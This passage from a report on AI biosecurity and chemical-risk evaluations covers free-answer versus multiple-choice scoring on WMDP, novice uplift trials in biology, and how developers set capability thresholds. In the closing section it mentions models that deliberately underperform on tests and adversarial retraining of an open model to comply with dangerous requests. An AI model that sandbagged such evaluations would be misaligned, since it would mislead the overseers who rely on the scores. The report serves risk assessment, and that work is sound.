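When Epifantsev and colleagues turned WMDP into a free-answer test, they reworded the questions that didn't stand on their own without the options. They reworded 176 of the 408 chemistry questions (43.1%), compared with 30.9% in biology and 13.1% in cybersecurity. Many changes were probably as trivial as their example, in which "Which of the following genes" became "What genes". The 43.1% therefore measures how often a chemistry question's wording refers to its options, and overstates how often the question needs them.

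Some questions do need their options. Suppose a question asks which metal melts at the lowest temperature and offers iron, copper, gold and lead. The answer is lead, but without the options it would be mercury. Other questions would have too many right answers if the options were removed. If a question asks which substance dissolves in water and offers salt, sand, wax and iron, only salt is right. Without that list, a model could correctly name thousands of other substances, and a grader who accepted only "salt" would mark it wrong.

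O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 biology questions before cloze scoring, half as many as Epifantsev and colleagues reworded. If the same ratio held in chemistry, about 88 questions, a fifth of the test, would have no sensible free-answer version. This estimate is rough because the two teams were looking for different problems.

No public study appears to have graded answers to the same hazardous chemistry questions with and without options. Epifantsev and colleagues came closest, but they checked the free answers only for refusals, so they did not need each reworded question to still have a single right answer. They have published the reworded questions, so another team could grade answers to them.

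The best indirect evidence is the drop of more than 20% that Chandak and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond. *ChemExplain* (2026) notes that GPQA includes some chemistry, but the figure also covers other sciences, and the questions are not about weapons.

### Tests that require a written answer

General chemistry tests also rely heavily on multiple choice. ChemBench, a test of undergraduate and graduate chemistry, has 2,788 questions, according to *ChemExplain*. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) reports that an overwhelming majority of them are multiple-choice. A model's overall ChemBench score is therefore close to a multiple-choice score. The few free-answer questions differ in content from the multiple-choice ones, so comparing scores on the two sets can't show the effect of the format.

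Runcie and colleagues object that models can often solve multiple-choice chemistry questions by elimination. For example, a model asked to pick the product of a reaction could count the atoms in each option and rule out those that don't match the starting materials. It might then find the right answer without being able to predict the reaction.

ChemIQ has 816 short-answer questions on organic chemistry, with no options to choose from. A program generates the questions, so new ones can replace them if models start to memorise the answers. The models work without chemistry software and read molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). The easiest tasks involve counting carbon atoms or rings. Harder ones involve predicting the product of a reaction or working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data, a standard laboratory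 measurement.

OpenAI's o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 answered 50–57% of the questions correctly when they reasoned at length. Three models that did not reason first, including GPT-4o, scored 3–7%. GPT-4o counted carbon atoms correctly only 4% of the time. o3-mini correctly matched the atoms in two written forms of the same molecule 52% of the time, and GPT-4o never did.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The effect of reasoning is still relevant, because the same model also scored higher when allowed to reason for longer. Reflection's chemistry scores were measured without reasoning and may therefore understate what the models could work out. The effect is probably smaller on WMDP, where more of the questions test recall.

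Free-answer questions do not always prevent lucky guesses. Models did better at counting rings than at counting carbon atoms, and Runcie and colleagues think this is partly because no molecule in the test had more than six rings. A guess between one and six is right about as often as a guess on a multiple-choice question with six options.

Free answers are easier to grade in chemistry than in biology. A molecule can have several valid names, and earlier tests usually accepted only the one in a reference database. ChemIQ accepts any name that a program can convert back into the correct structure. Evaluators could therefore grade many free answers in chemistry without paying experts or relying on another model's judgement. The reasoning models scored 29–44% on ChemIQ's naming task.

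Other tasks are harder to grade fairly. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a test of 319 problems in which models write out the individual steps of a reaction. Gemini 3 Pro matched the reference exactly in 22.3% of cases, though this figure apparently covers only one of the test's three sets. No model solved much of the other two. According to the paper, exact-match scoring may give too little credit to other plausible pathways.

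Scoring only the final answer also overestimates a model's ability when invalid reasoning happens to lead to the right molecule, as *From Answers to States* (2026) warns. This can happen whether the model selects the molecule from a list or writes it out.

The low scores on ChemIQ and the reaction test show that models had difficulty constructing chemical answers. Neither test has a multiple-choice version, so the results don't show how much higher the models would have scored if given answer options.

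### Written procedures in chemistry

*ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest chemical counterpart to the protocol tests in biology. It has 7,306 tasks in six formats, based on 500 organic reactions. A model may have to order the steps, judge whether a step is feasible, judge the conditions, supply a missing step, choose between contrasting alternatives or explain the reason for a step. Each procedure has a fixed structure, so a program can check many of the answers.

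ChemReason-Bench uses the same reactions across formats, so it is better suited to comparing formats than tests with separate sets of questions. But the tasks also differ, and judging whether a temperature is reasonable is easier than writing a missing step.

The only scores available come from *Can Large Language Models Design Chemical Synthesis?*, a secondary summary by Data Party THU. It reports that GPT-5.2 ranked first among 18 models, scoring 70.3 overall but 51.65 on supplying a missing step, the hardest task. If the overall score is a plain average of the six formats, GPT-5.2 averaged about 74 on the other five. Guessing could explain some of this 22-point gap, since a model has an even chance of guessing correctly whether a step is feasible but almost no chance of guessing a missing step. Models can also lose points on the missing step by getting the required structure wrong.

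According to the same summary, some models' written answers were inconsistent with the options they chose. This would be direct evidence that the format matters, but the summary isn't fully reliable. In the summary, a small model trained on similar tasks performed about as well as the leading commercial systems, while Zhang and colleagues write that it still trailed the strongest models. Some of the small model's improvement may have come from practice with the format, because the training tasks used the same templates as the test.

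### What making a chemical weapon takes besides recall

Someone making a dangerous chemical has to obtain the materials, avoid injury, and produce enough of it at sufficient purity. Public tests cover some of this, but only through written questions and tasks.

Materials are hard to acquire because governments and suppliers control many of them. WMDP chemistry includes questions on procurement, but a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to help someone get past a supplier's checks. The test also covers purification and analysis, but a person needs equipment and practice to separate a product from its impurities and to check whether the synthesis worked.

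Producing more of a chemical takes more than multiplying the quantities. A pot that is twice as large in every direction holds eight times as much but loses heat through only four times the surface. A reaction that stays cool in a small flask can therefore overheat in a large vessel. None of the chemistry tests discussed here lists scale-up as a topic. ChemReason-Bench comes nearest, with questions about whether temperatures and durations are reasonable. Meta has private biology tests that do cover scaling up production.

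According to *LabOPBench* (2026), LabSafety Bench uses multiple-choice questions and open-ended scenarios to test whether models can identify laboratory hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. *LabOPBench* itself tests open-ended judgements about experiments, because a model may recognise that something has gone wrong but still explain it incorrectly or recommend the wrong action.

A model's high score on a chemical safety test isn't alarming in itself, since students and professional chemists need the same knowledge. The score would matter more if fear of injury were the main thing stopping an attacker, but testing models can't show whether it is.

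### How much weaker the evidence is than in biology

Code World Model's risk assessment covers both chemical and biological weapons, but WMDP is its only chemistry test. Meta ran nine other tests in biology, including repairs to faulty protocols and practical questions about pathogens. On one of them, Code World Model scored 69.5% on the 200 questions with a single right answer and 28.7% on the 100 with several. This comparison is loose because the questions differ, and Meta has no chemistry test that allows a similar one.

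Reflection's biology evidence for Beam included 96 free-answer research questions, tasks in which the model designed DNA with software, and the small trial with novices. For chemical weapons, Reflection reported only WMDP results. Brueckner and colleagues' survey of scientific tests has a similar imbalance. They list three biology tests on written procedures and one chemistry test, ChemReason-Bench, though they don't claim the list is complete.

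Estimates of how much answer options raise chemistry scores have to rely on results from biology and general science. The effect could be larger in chemistry, because more chemistry questions refer to their options and models have struggled to write out structures and reaction steps. But it could be small for questions with a one-word answer, as it was when RAND asked models to name biological software and let them search the web.

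A developer could measure the gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores in chemistry with a fairly small test. If about 320 of the WMDP chemistry questions still made sense without options, a model with its safeguards switched off could answer them in both formats, and the standard error on the difference in scores would be at most four points. That is precise enough to detect a 20-point gap, roughly the size O'Brien and colleagues found in biology with cloze scoring.

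## What happened when novices used the models

The test scores discussed so far come from models working alone, but uplift also depends on the person using the model. Two biology studies published in February 2026, one done at a computer and one in a laboratory, measured uplift by comparing beginners who had models with beginners who had only the internet. No similar trial in chemistry seems to be public.

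### Questions and tasks at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, tested two groups of novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through question sets over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with a science or engineering background and some programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

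Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to an hour and a half for a typical multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants without models had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results.

Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy on these difficult questions rose by a factor of about 3.5, from roughly 5% to over 17%, so they still got most of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, which mistakes the change in odds for the change in accuracy.

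| Test | Form of answer | Internet only | With models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | All true statements | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | All true statements | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | All true statements | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | One option | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
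| Humanity's Last Exam | One answer | – | 27.8% | 10.7% | – |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | Working code | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | Written stages | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The figures for models alone are averages over several models for the pathogen test and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions from many fields). For the other two tests, each figure appears to be the score of the best model on that test.

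Models could help novices a great deal whether or not a question came with answer options. They raised scores about fivefold on the VCT, fourfold on the pathogen test and nearly fivefold on the first coding task. Novices with models also did better on a second coding task, controlling simulated laboratory robots, but both groups scored zero on a third. Only about 15 people attempted each coding task, so the first task's scores of 77.8% with models and 16.7% without could be as few as seven successes out of nine and one out of six. The gain on that task is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

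The VCT leaves out questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This makes the uplift look larger, because a model helps less on topics that a web search explains well. The internet-only group scored 5.1%, which is within the range expected from marking statements at random.

The comparison with experts also favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. On the VCT, two participants attempted each of 60 questions. If one of the two had access to models each time, the standard error on the 27.7% is about six points, as large as the novices' lead over the experts. The novices led by ten points on the pathogen test, but it had only 40 questions. The experts did better on the molecular biology test.

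### A long task with no gain

In Long-Form Virology, participants work through a complex virology protocol in six stages, without answer options. The researchers first gave everyone two hours to study the published paper describing the underlying method. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues think the paper explains this result, because participants could read one article instead of searching for the right literature. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, also writes in its summary of the study that the paper probably reduced the benefit of having a model. If so, much of a model's value to a beginner may come from finding and selecting sources. A real attacker would have to find the paper first, so giving participants the paper hides any uplift in that step. But the result suggests novices who already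 have a good source may gain little from asking a model to explain it.

Neither conclusion is firm. About 15 people took the test, and the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the last stage, so they scored it on seven criteria instead of ten. The group with models did better on the fourth stage, while the internet-only group did better on the second, third and fifth.

Scale Labs also writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. The coding task on DNA fragments fits this, but Long-Form Virology was the longest task and showed no gain.

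### What novices lost in using the models

The best models often scored higher alone than novices did with a model's help. Novices with models scored about half as high as models alone on the molecular biology test, and 18 points lower on LAB-Bench. Both groups answered questions from the same tests, so the type of question explains little of this gap. The novices lost correct information at some point between receiving the model's answer and submitting their own.

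Some of the loss came from having to choose between models. Participants could consult several but didn't know which was best, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers. Under exact-match scoring, a novice who changed even one of a model's correct judgements got no credit for the question.

Most participants (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, but beginners have little to check an answer against. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those with only the internet about 35%. The models therefore made novices somewhat less overconfident, but their confidence was still far too high.

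Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This makes sense on a test where the model is right more often than the novice. Deferring would be a worse strategy in a laboratory, where a wrong instruction can waste a week's work and the novice can't tell which instruction is wrong.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of the opposite pattern, that novices improved on the models. Novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but the test had only 18 questions, and 27.8% matches five right answers. A few participants also found questions from the test posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

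Refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. They used language models to look for such indications in participants' written comments. This method is noisy, since it also found mentions of refusals among 22% of internet-only participants, who had no model. A participant might also have given up on a refused question without commenting on it.

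### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Most were undergraduates, and about half of all participants came from a biological field. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

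Participants had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which imitated the main steps in making a virus from its genetic code.

The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols. Participants had to work out a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without help from staff. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so refusals probably had little effect. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had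 produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. The table gives the success rates for each task. The rates for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
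| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The P value for the core sequence was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The trial therefore found no evidence that models helped people complete the whole sequence, but only nine people completed it, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The interval runs from a quarter to more than two and a half times the internet-only success rate.

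Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the sequence, far more than actually did. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives the organisation "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is reasonable if a large effect means much more than a tripling of the odds, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

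The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that models help at all. If 20% of novices succeeded without models, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with them, with an interval of 15% to 52%. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

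### Faster progress and wrong reagents

Cell culture showed the clearest benefit. Participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those without models. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so a single significant result could be due to chance.

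People with models also got further before they stopped. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group got that far. Each step depends on the ones before it, so these are not 21 separate successes. The first step in every task was reporting that one had started, so a model that encouraged beginners to start would raise the later counts too. When the researchers analysed how far each person got on each task, the probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

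In cloning, participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but they requested the correct materials at a similar rate. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Laurent and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models alone on long DNA sequences.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because participants who found them useful could split their votes among several. Participants with access to models also used them more than any single website.

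As the weeks passed, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs was helping. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the tasks don't seem to have been harder for one group than for the other.

### Comparing the two results

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, sets the two studies side by side.

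According to the 2026 review, the contrast indicates that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The headline figures exaggerate the contrast, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. With a baseline accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio corresponds to a success ratio of about 3.6, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The interval for the laboratory result extends up to 2.62, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

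Ratios also depend on how many people succeed without help. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect model could not have raised that rate more than 1.8 times. Models multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8, still well below 4.16. The core sequence is a fairer comparison, since its internet-only success rate of 6.6% was close to the 5% in the computer study. Models had plenty of room to raise completion of the core sequence, but it did not rise.

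The participants also differed in background, as most of those who answered the question sets came from outside science, while about half of those in the laboratory came from a biological field. The review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in cell culture, but their trial was a weak test because few of the participants had much experience.

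Neither study gave people the same problem with and without answer options, so neither can measure how much performance falls without the options. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on existing tests of cloning scenarios, but in the laboratory the same models had to supply sequences and reagents themselves, and often got them wrong. This would be expected if the models were better at recognising a good cloning plan than at producing one, although the laboratory problems were also different.

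Removing the answer options from a test would close only part of this gap, because the questions would still contain an expert's description of the experiment. A novice who takes the VCT can paste that description into a chatbot, including the details that matter. At the bench, the novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it, perhaps without knowing the word for what they see. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the test questions in technical language.

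Some of the loss in the laboratory probably came from how people used the models. Forty percent of participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed culture might have been more informative than a beginner's description. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

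Using the wrong reagents in cloning is a different kind of failure, because manual skill can't make up for the wrong material. A novice who asked a clear question could still get a wrong answer, so not every failure at the bench is evidence of missing tacit knowledge. A third group with an expert on call could help separate the causes. If those novices also failed, the likely obstacle would be poor manual skill. If they succeeded, the likely obstacle for novices using the models would be the models' advice or the way they asked for it.

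### How much tacit knowledge holds novices back

In the internet-only group, 55% succeeded at cell culture in eight weeks without a mentor, although people usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task hard for beginners. The result also supports Ho and Berg's view that sceptics may overrate this barrier. Some knowledge that people call tacit may only be hard to put in writing, and a video can convey it.

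Active Site also sees signs that models modestly helped with tasks that involve tacit knowledge, which would fit the results for cell culture. But few participants completed the core sequence, even in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already bought. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, since it would also require acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and connecting the tasks into one project. It could be easier in others, since participants in the trial could not ask anyone for advice or study outside the sessions, and had only eight weeks.

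Automation could make manual skill matter less. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments and people carry them out, which still takes manual skill. It also raises the possibility of automating the laboratory work itself, which would remove that need. The novices' gains on the robot task suggest that models could help a beginner write a robot's instructions. However, that task used simulated equipment, and a beginner would still need access to a real robot and someone to load and maintain it.

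Results from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, are more worrying than those of the Active Site trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. The institute also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

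The fivefold figure is for written protocols, so it is closer to the computer study than to the core sequence in the laboratory. Novices' success with a model shows uplift only if a similar group without one did worse, and Transformer gives no success rate for such a group. These results also came out before both February 2026 studies, so they are not a later test of the same question.

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to be public. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and scores on practical biology tests have risen considerably since then. Newer models might change the result most in cloning, because the 2025 models' wrong sequences and reagents held people back there, and search and code execution have since raised models' scores on designing cloning projects.

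## What multiple-choice scores can show about a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Developers tend to define it by what people could do with the model. Ho and Berg describe the threshold that Anthropic applied in 2025 as covering models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and use them. Trials with novices come closest to measuring this kind of help, but they are rare, so developers mostly have to decide from test scores whether a model has reached the threshold.

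### How developers use the scores

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 for biological risk in July 2026, it ran only automated tests, with no human trials or sessions with expert testers, because it judged that the model did not go beyond the earlier Claude Mythos 5. For known weapons, it used three kinds of test, each with a cut-off for "notable" capability. The cut-off on each of two long virology tasks was 0.80, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. On the VCT, the cut-off was the experts' average of 22.1%, and Opus 5 scored 59%. The third test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening. Its lower warning level requires success with all ten targets, and Opus 5 succeeded with seven.

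Opus 5 therefore crossed the cut-off on two of the three kinds of test, but this did not trigger new safeguards. Anthropic kept the protections it already used for Opus 4.8 and relied partly on other evidence to conclude that Opus 5 fell short of the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy change consistent with this decision. Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

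OpenAI compares its models with experts on tests with and without answer options. The list of tests it published in June 2026 for a specialised model also includes tasks on protein and DNA design. In 2025, OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not retrain the open-weight gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" threshold, and that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

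Meta and Reflection, which also release open-weight models, compare their models with ones that anyone can already download. Meta found that Code World Model performed at or below the level of three such models and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add risk. Reflection compared Beam with twelve such models and rated its risk "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models.

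Less is public about Google DeepMind's and xAI's decisions. In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They found no published information on whether xAI tested for biological risk. xAI now publishes scores, and it interpreted Grok 4.5's scores as a sign of limited uplift.

Decisions about capability thresholds use three kinds of cut-off: a fixed score, the score of human experts, and the scores of models already released. The multiple-choice format distorts each one differently.

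### A fixed score

Suppose a developer tightened its safeguards for any model that scored at least 60% on WMDP biology, a threshold invented for this example. OLMo 2 7B would pass the threshold on the full test, where it scores 67%. It would fall below it with 58% when the test leaves out questions that three models could all answer from the options alone, and with 43% under cloze scoring, which never shows the options side by side. The developer's decision would therefore depend on which version of the test it ran.

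The three results are consistent because 60% does not mean the same thing on each version. Gemma 3 4B scored 61%, 52% and 36% on the three versions. A developer that set the cut-off at Gemma's score each time would find OLMo above it on all three. A fixed cut-off therefore works only for the format it was set for, and removing cues or answer options without lowering the cut-off makes every model look safer.

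Setting the cut-off well is harder than adjusting it. Ideally, a developer would run trials with many models, find out which ones help novices, and see what those models score on the test. Nobody has run enough trials to do this, so a figure such as 0.80 is a judgement. Which side of the cut-off a model falls on can also vary between runs. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and could easily have scored below 0.80 in another run.

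Readers can't always tell what a fixed cut-off means. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's 2025 trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, and the cut-off for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, a fivefold improvement to 125% would be impossible.

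### An expert baseline

Comparing a model's score with experts' scores on the same test removes some of the distortion, because experts also make lucky guesses and see the same cues. The effect of blind guessing cancels out if the model and the experts know the same number of answers, but the effect of cues cancels out only if both use them equally well.

Suppose an expert knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses blindly on the rest. The expert scores 70%. A model that knows 40% of the answers, but gets half of the others right from the wording of the options, also scores 70%. A developer would conclude that the model matches the expert, although the expert knows 1.5 times as many answers.

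Whether a model outscores experts can depend on the test. In OpenAI's 2025 results, every model compared beat the 80th-percentile expert on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge but scored below the expert baselines on the two short-answer troubleshooting tests. The questions also differed, so the presence of answer options may explain only part of the difference in results.

The human baseline also varies. Anthropic uses 22.1% for virology troubleshooting, while OpenAI used 31% for GPT-6 Astra. For an earlier set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, OpenAI gave an average human score of 40%. A model that scored 35% would beat the first two figures but fall below the third. The question sets, the scoring and the choice of experts may all contribute to these differences, so a claim that a model "exceeds experts" should include the conditions under which the experts took the test.

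Expert baselines also separate today's models poorly. Even the small Code World Model scored 32.7% on SecureBio's molecular biology test, where the median expert scored 33%, and 31.2% on its pathogen test, where experts scored 31%. The model would have fallen just below an expert cut-off on the first test and just above it on the second. Meta cleared it for release on these scores because the other open models did at least as well.

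### The level of released models

Comparing a new model with released ones removes the most distortion, at least in principle. If the format adds ten points to every model's score, the difference between two models stays the same. Written out, with $K$ for what a model can do without help from the format and $F$ for the points the format adds,

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = (K_{\text{new}} - K_{\text{old}}) + (F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}).$$

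The effect of the format cancels out of a comparison between two models only if both gain equally from it. If the format adds 15 points to the old model's score and 5 to the new model's, the new model can be ten points better without those gains and still get the same score.

Models seem to differ in how much visible answer options help them. On the same WMDP questions, Llama 3.1 beat Tulu when the options were visible but lost to it under cloze scoring. In Meta's results, Qwen3-Coder beat Code World Model on WMDP biology, 83.2% to 78.1%, but lost on BioLP-bench, which has no answer options, 12.5% to 17.7%. The margins of error don't overlap on either test, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, the two tests cover different skills, so the reversal can't be attributed to format alone.

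Beam's rank among the 13 models that Reflection tested depended heavily on the task. It came first on the pathogen test, by only 0.3 points, but eighth on free-answer research questions and eleventh at designing DNA fragments with software. Most of these results fit Reflection's conclusion that Beam falls within the existing range, but a developer that looked only at the pathogen test would have seen Beam as the new leader.

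Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Mythos 5 shows more clearly how multiple-choice scores can mislead. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on the VCT (59% to 56%) and about as well on the automated tests overall. Anthropic also asked both models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000 and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other, where it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are thin evidence, but Anthropic used them to support its judgement that Mythos 5 is the stronger model, whereas the VCT scores alone would have put Opus 5 ahead.

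The comparison also depends on when the developer makes it. SecureBio found that a version of gpt-oss-120b retrained to be as dangerous as possible generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open model that it knew of. But other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 before OpenAI finished its assessment, which led OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss-120b no longer significantly advanced the state of the art.

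Comparing each new model with those already released creates a risk of drift. Suppose developers may release any model that scores no more than two points above the best one available. After ten releases, the best model could score 20 points higher than at the start without any release having broken the rule. Even when the comparison shows that a new model adds little, it can't show that the released models are safe.

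### What passing and failing reveal

A very high score is weak evidence of danger if harmless models get it too. Suppose a test has become so easy that 99% of models that give real uplift score above the cut-off, along with 90% of those that don't. If the developer thought before the test that its new model had a 30% chance of giving uplift, a score above the cut-off should raise that estimate to only about 32%.

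In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models in this position, 300 give uplift, of which 297 pass and 3 fail. Of the 700 that don't give uplift, 630 pass and 70 fail. Passing therefore raises the probability that a model gives uplift from 30% to 32% (297 of the 927 that pass), while failing lowers it to 4% (3 of the 73 that fail).

The same result follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form. If $U$ means that the model gives uplift,

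$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{not } U \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid U)}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not } U)}.$$

The last fraction is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, for a pass, which hardly changes the odds, and 0.01/0.10 for a fail, which divides them by ten. A saturated test can therefore provide evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but almost no evidence that it has one.

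The table compares this test with two harder ones. All the figures are invented, and each row starts from the same 30%.

| Test | Models with uplift that pass | Models without uplift that pass | Chance of uplift after a pass | Chance of uplift after a fail | Share of all models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated multiple choice | 99% | 90% | 32% | 4% | 7% |
| Harder multiple choice | 99% | 50% | 46% | 1% | 35% |
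| Protocol work | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% | 59% |

The last column shows the practical problem with a saturated test. A fail would be very reassuring, but only 7% of models fail. Leading models score around 90% on WMDP biology, so nearly all of them would pass at any cut-off low enough to catch every dangerous model, and the developer would learn almost nothing.

Passing the protocol test is the strongest evidence in the table that a model is dangerous, because few harmless models pass. The test is slightly worse than either multiple-choice test at ruling out danger, because one in ten dangerous models fails it. A real model that fails might still help a novice find sources or choose materials, even though it can't repair a protocol by itself.

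### When a fail is misleading

A failing score is reassuring only if the evaluator brought out the model's best performance, which is called "elicitation", and the model did not deliberately underperform. Under-elicitation makes a score too low, so it counteracts the inflation from guessing, cues and recognition.

Suppose careless prompting made one in ten of the models that would have passed the saturated test fail instead, whether or not they give uplift. About 33 models with uplift would now fail, along with 133 without it. The chance of uplift after a fail would rise from 4% to 20%, while the chance after a pass would still be 32%. A fail was the only useful result, and careless testing would make it much weaker evidence that a model doesn't give uplift.

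Developers use several methods to avoid this. Meta tried a range of system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's question) and reported the best result. Code World Model did best on the text-only biology and chemistry tests with no system prompt. Meta also gave every model a large reasoning budget and used a second model to extract answers that were in the wrong format.

Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 5, including one without its safety training, and reported the highest score on each test. Reporting the highest score guards against underestimating the model because one version did poorly. It also inflates the score a little, since the highest of several noisy results tends to exceed the true value.

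The most thorough method is to retrain the model as an attacker might. OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with dangerous requests, trained it to browse the web and added biology data from human experts. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. Meta did not retrain Code World Model this way, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is risky for an open-weight model, since one expert could retrain it and share the result with everyone else.

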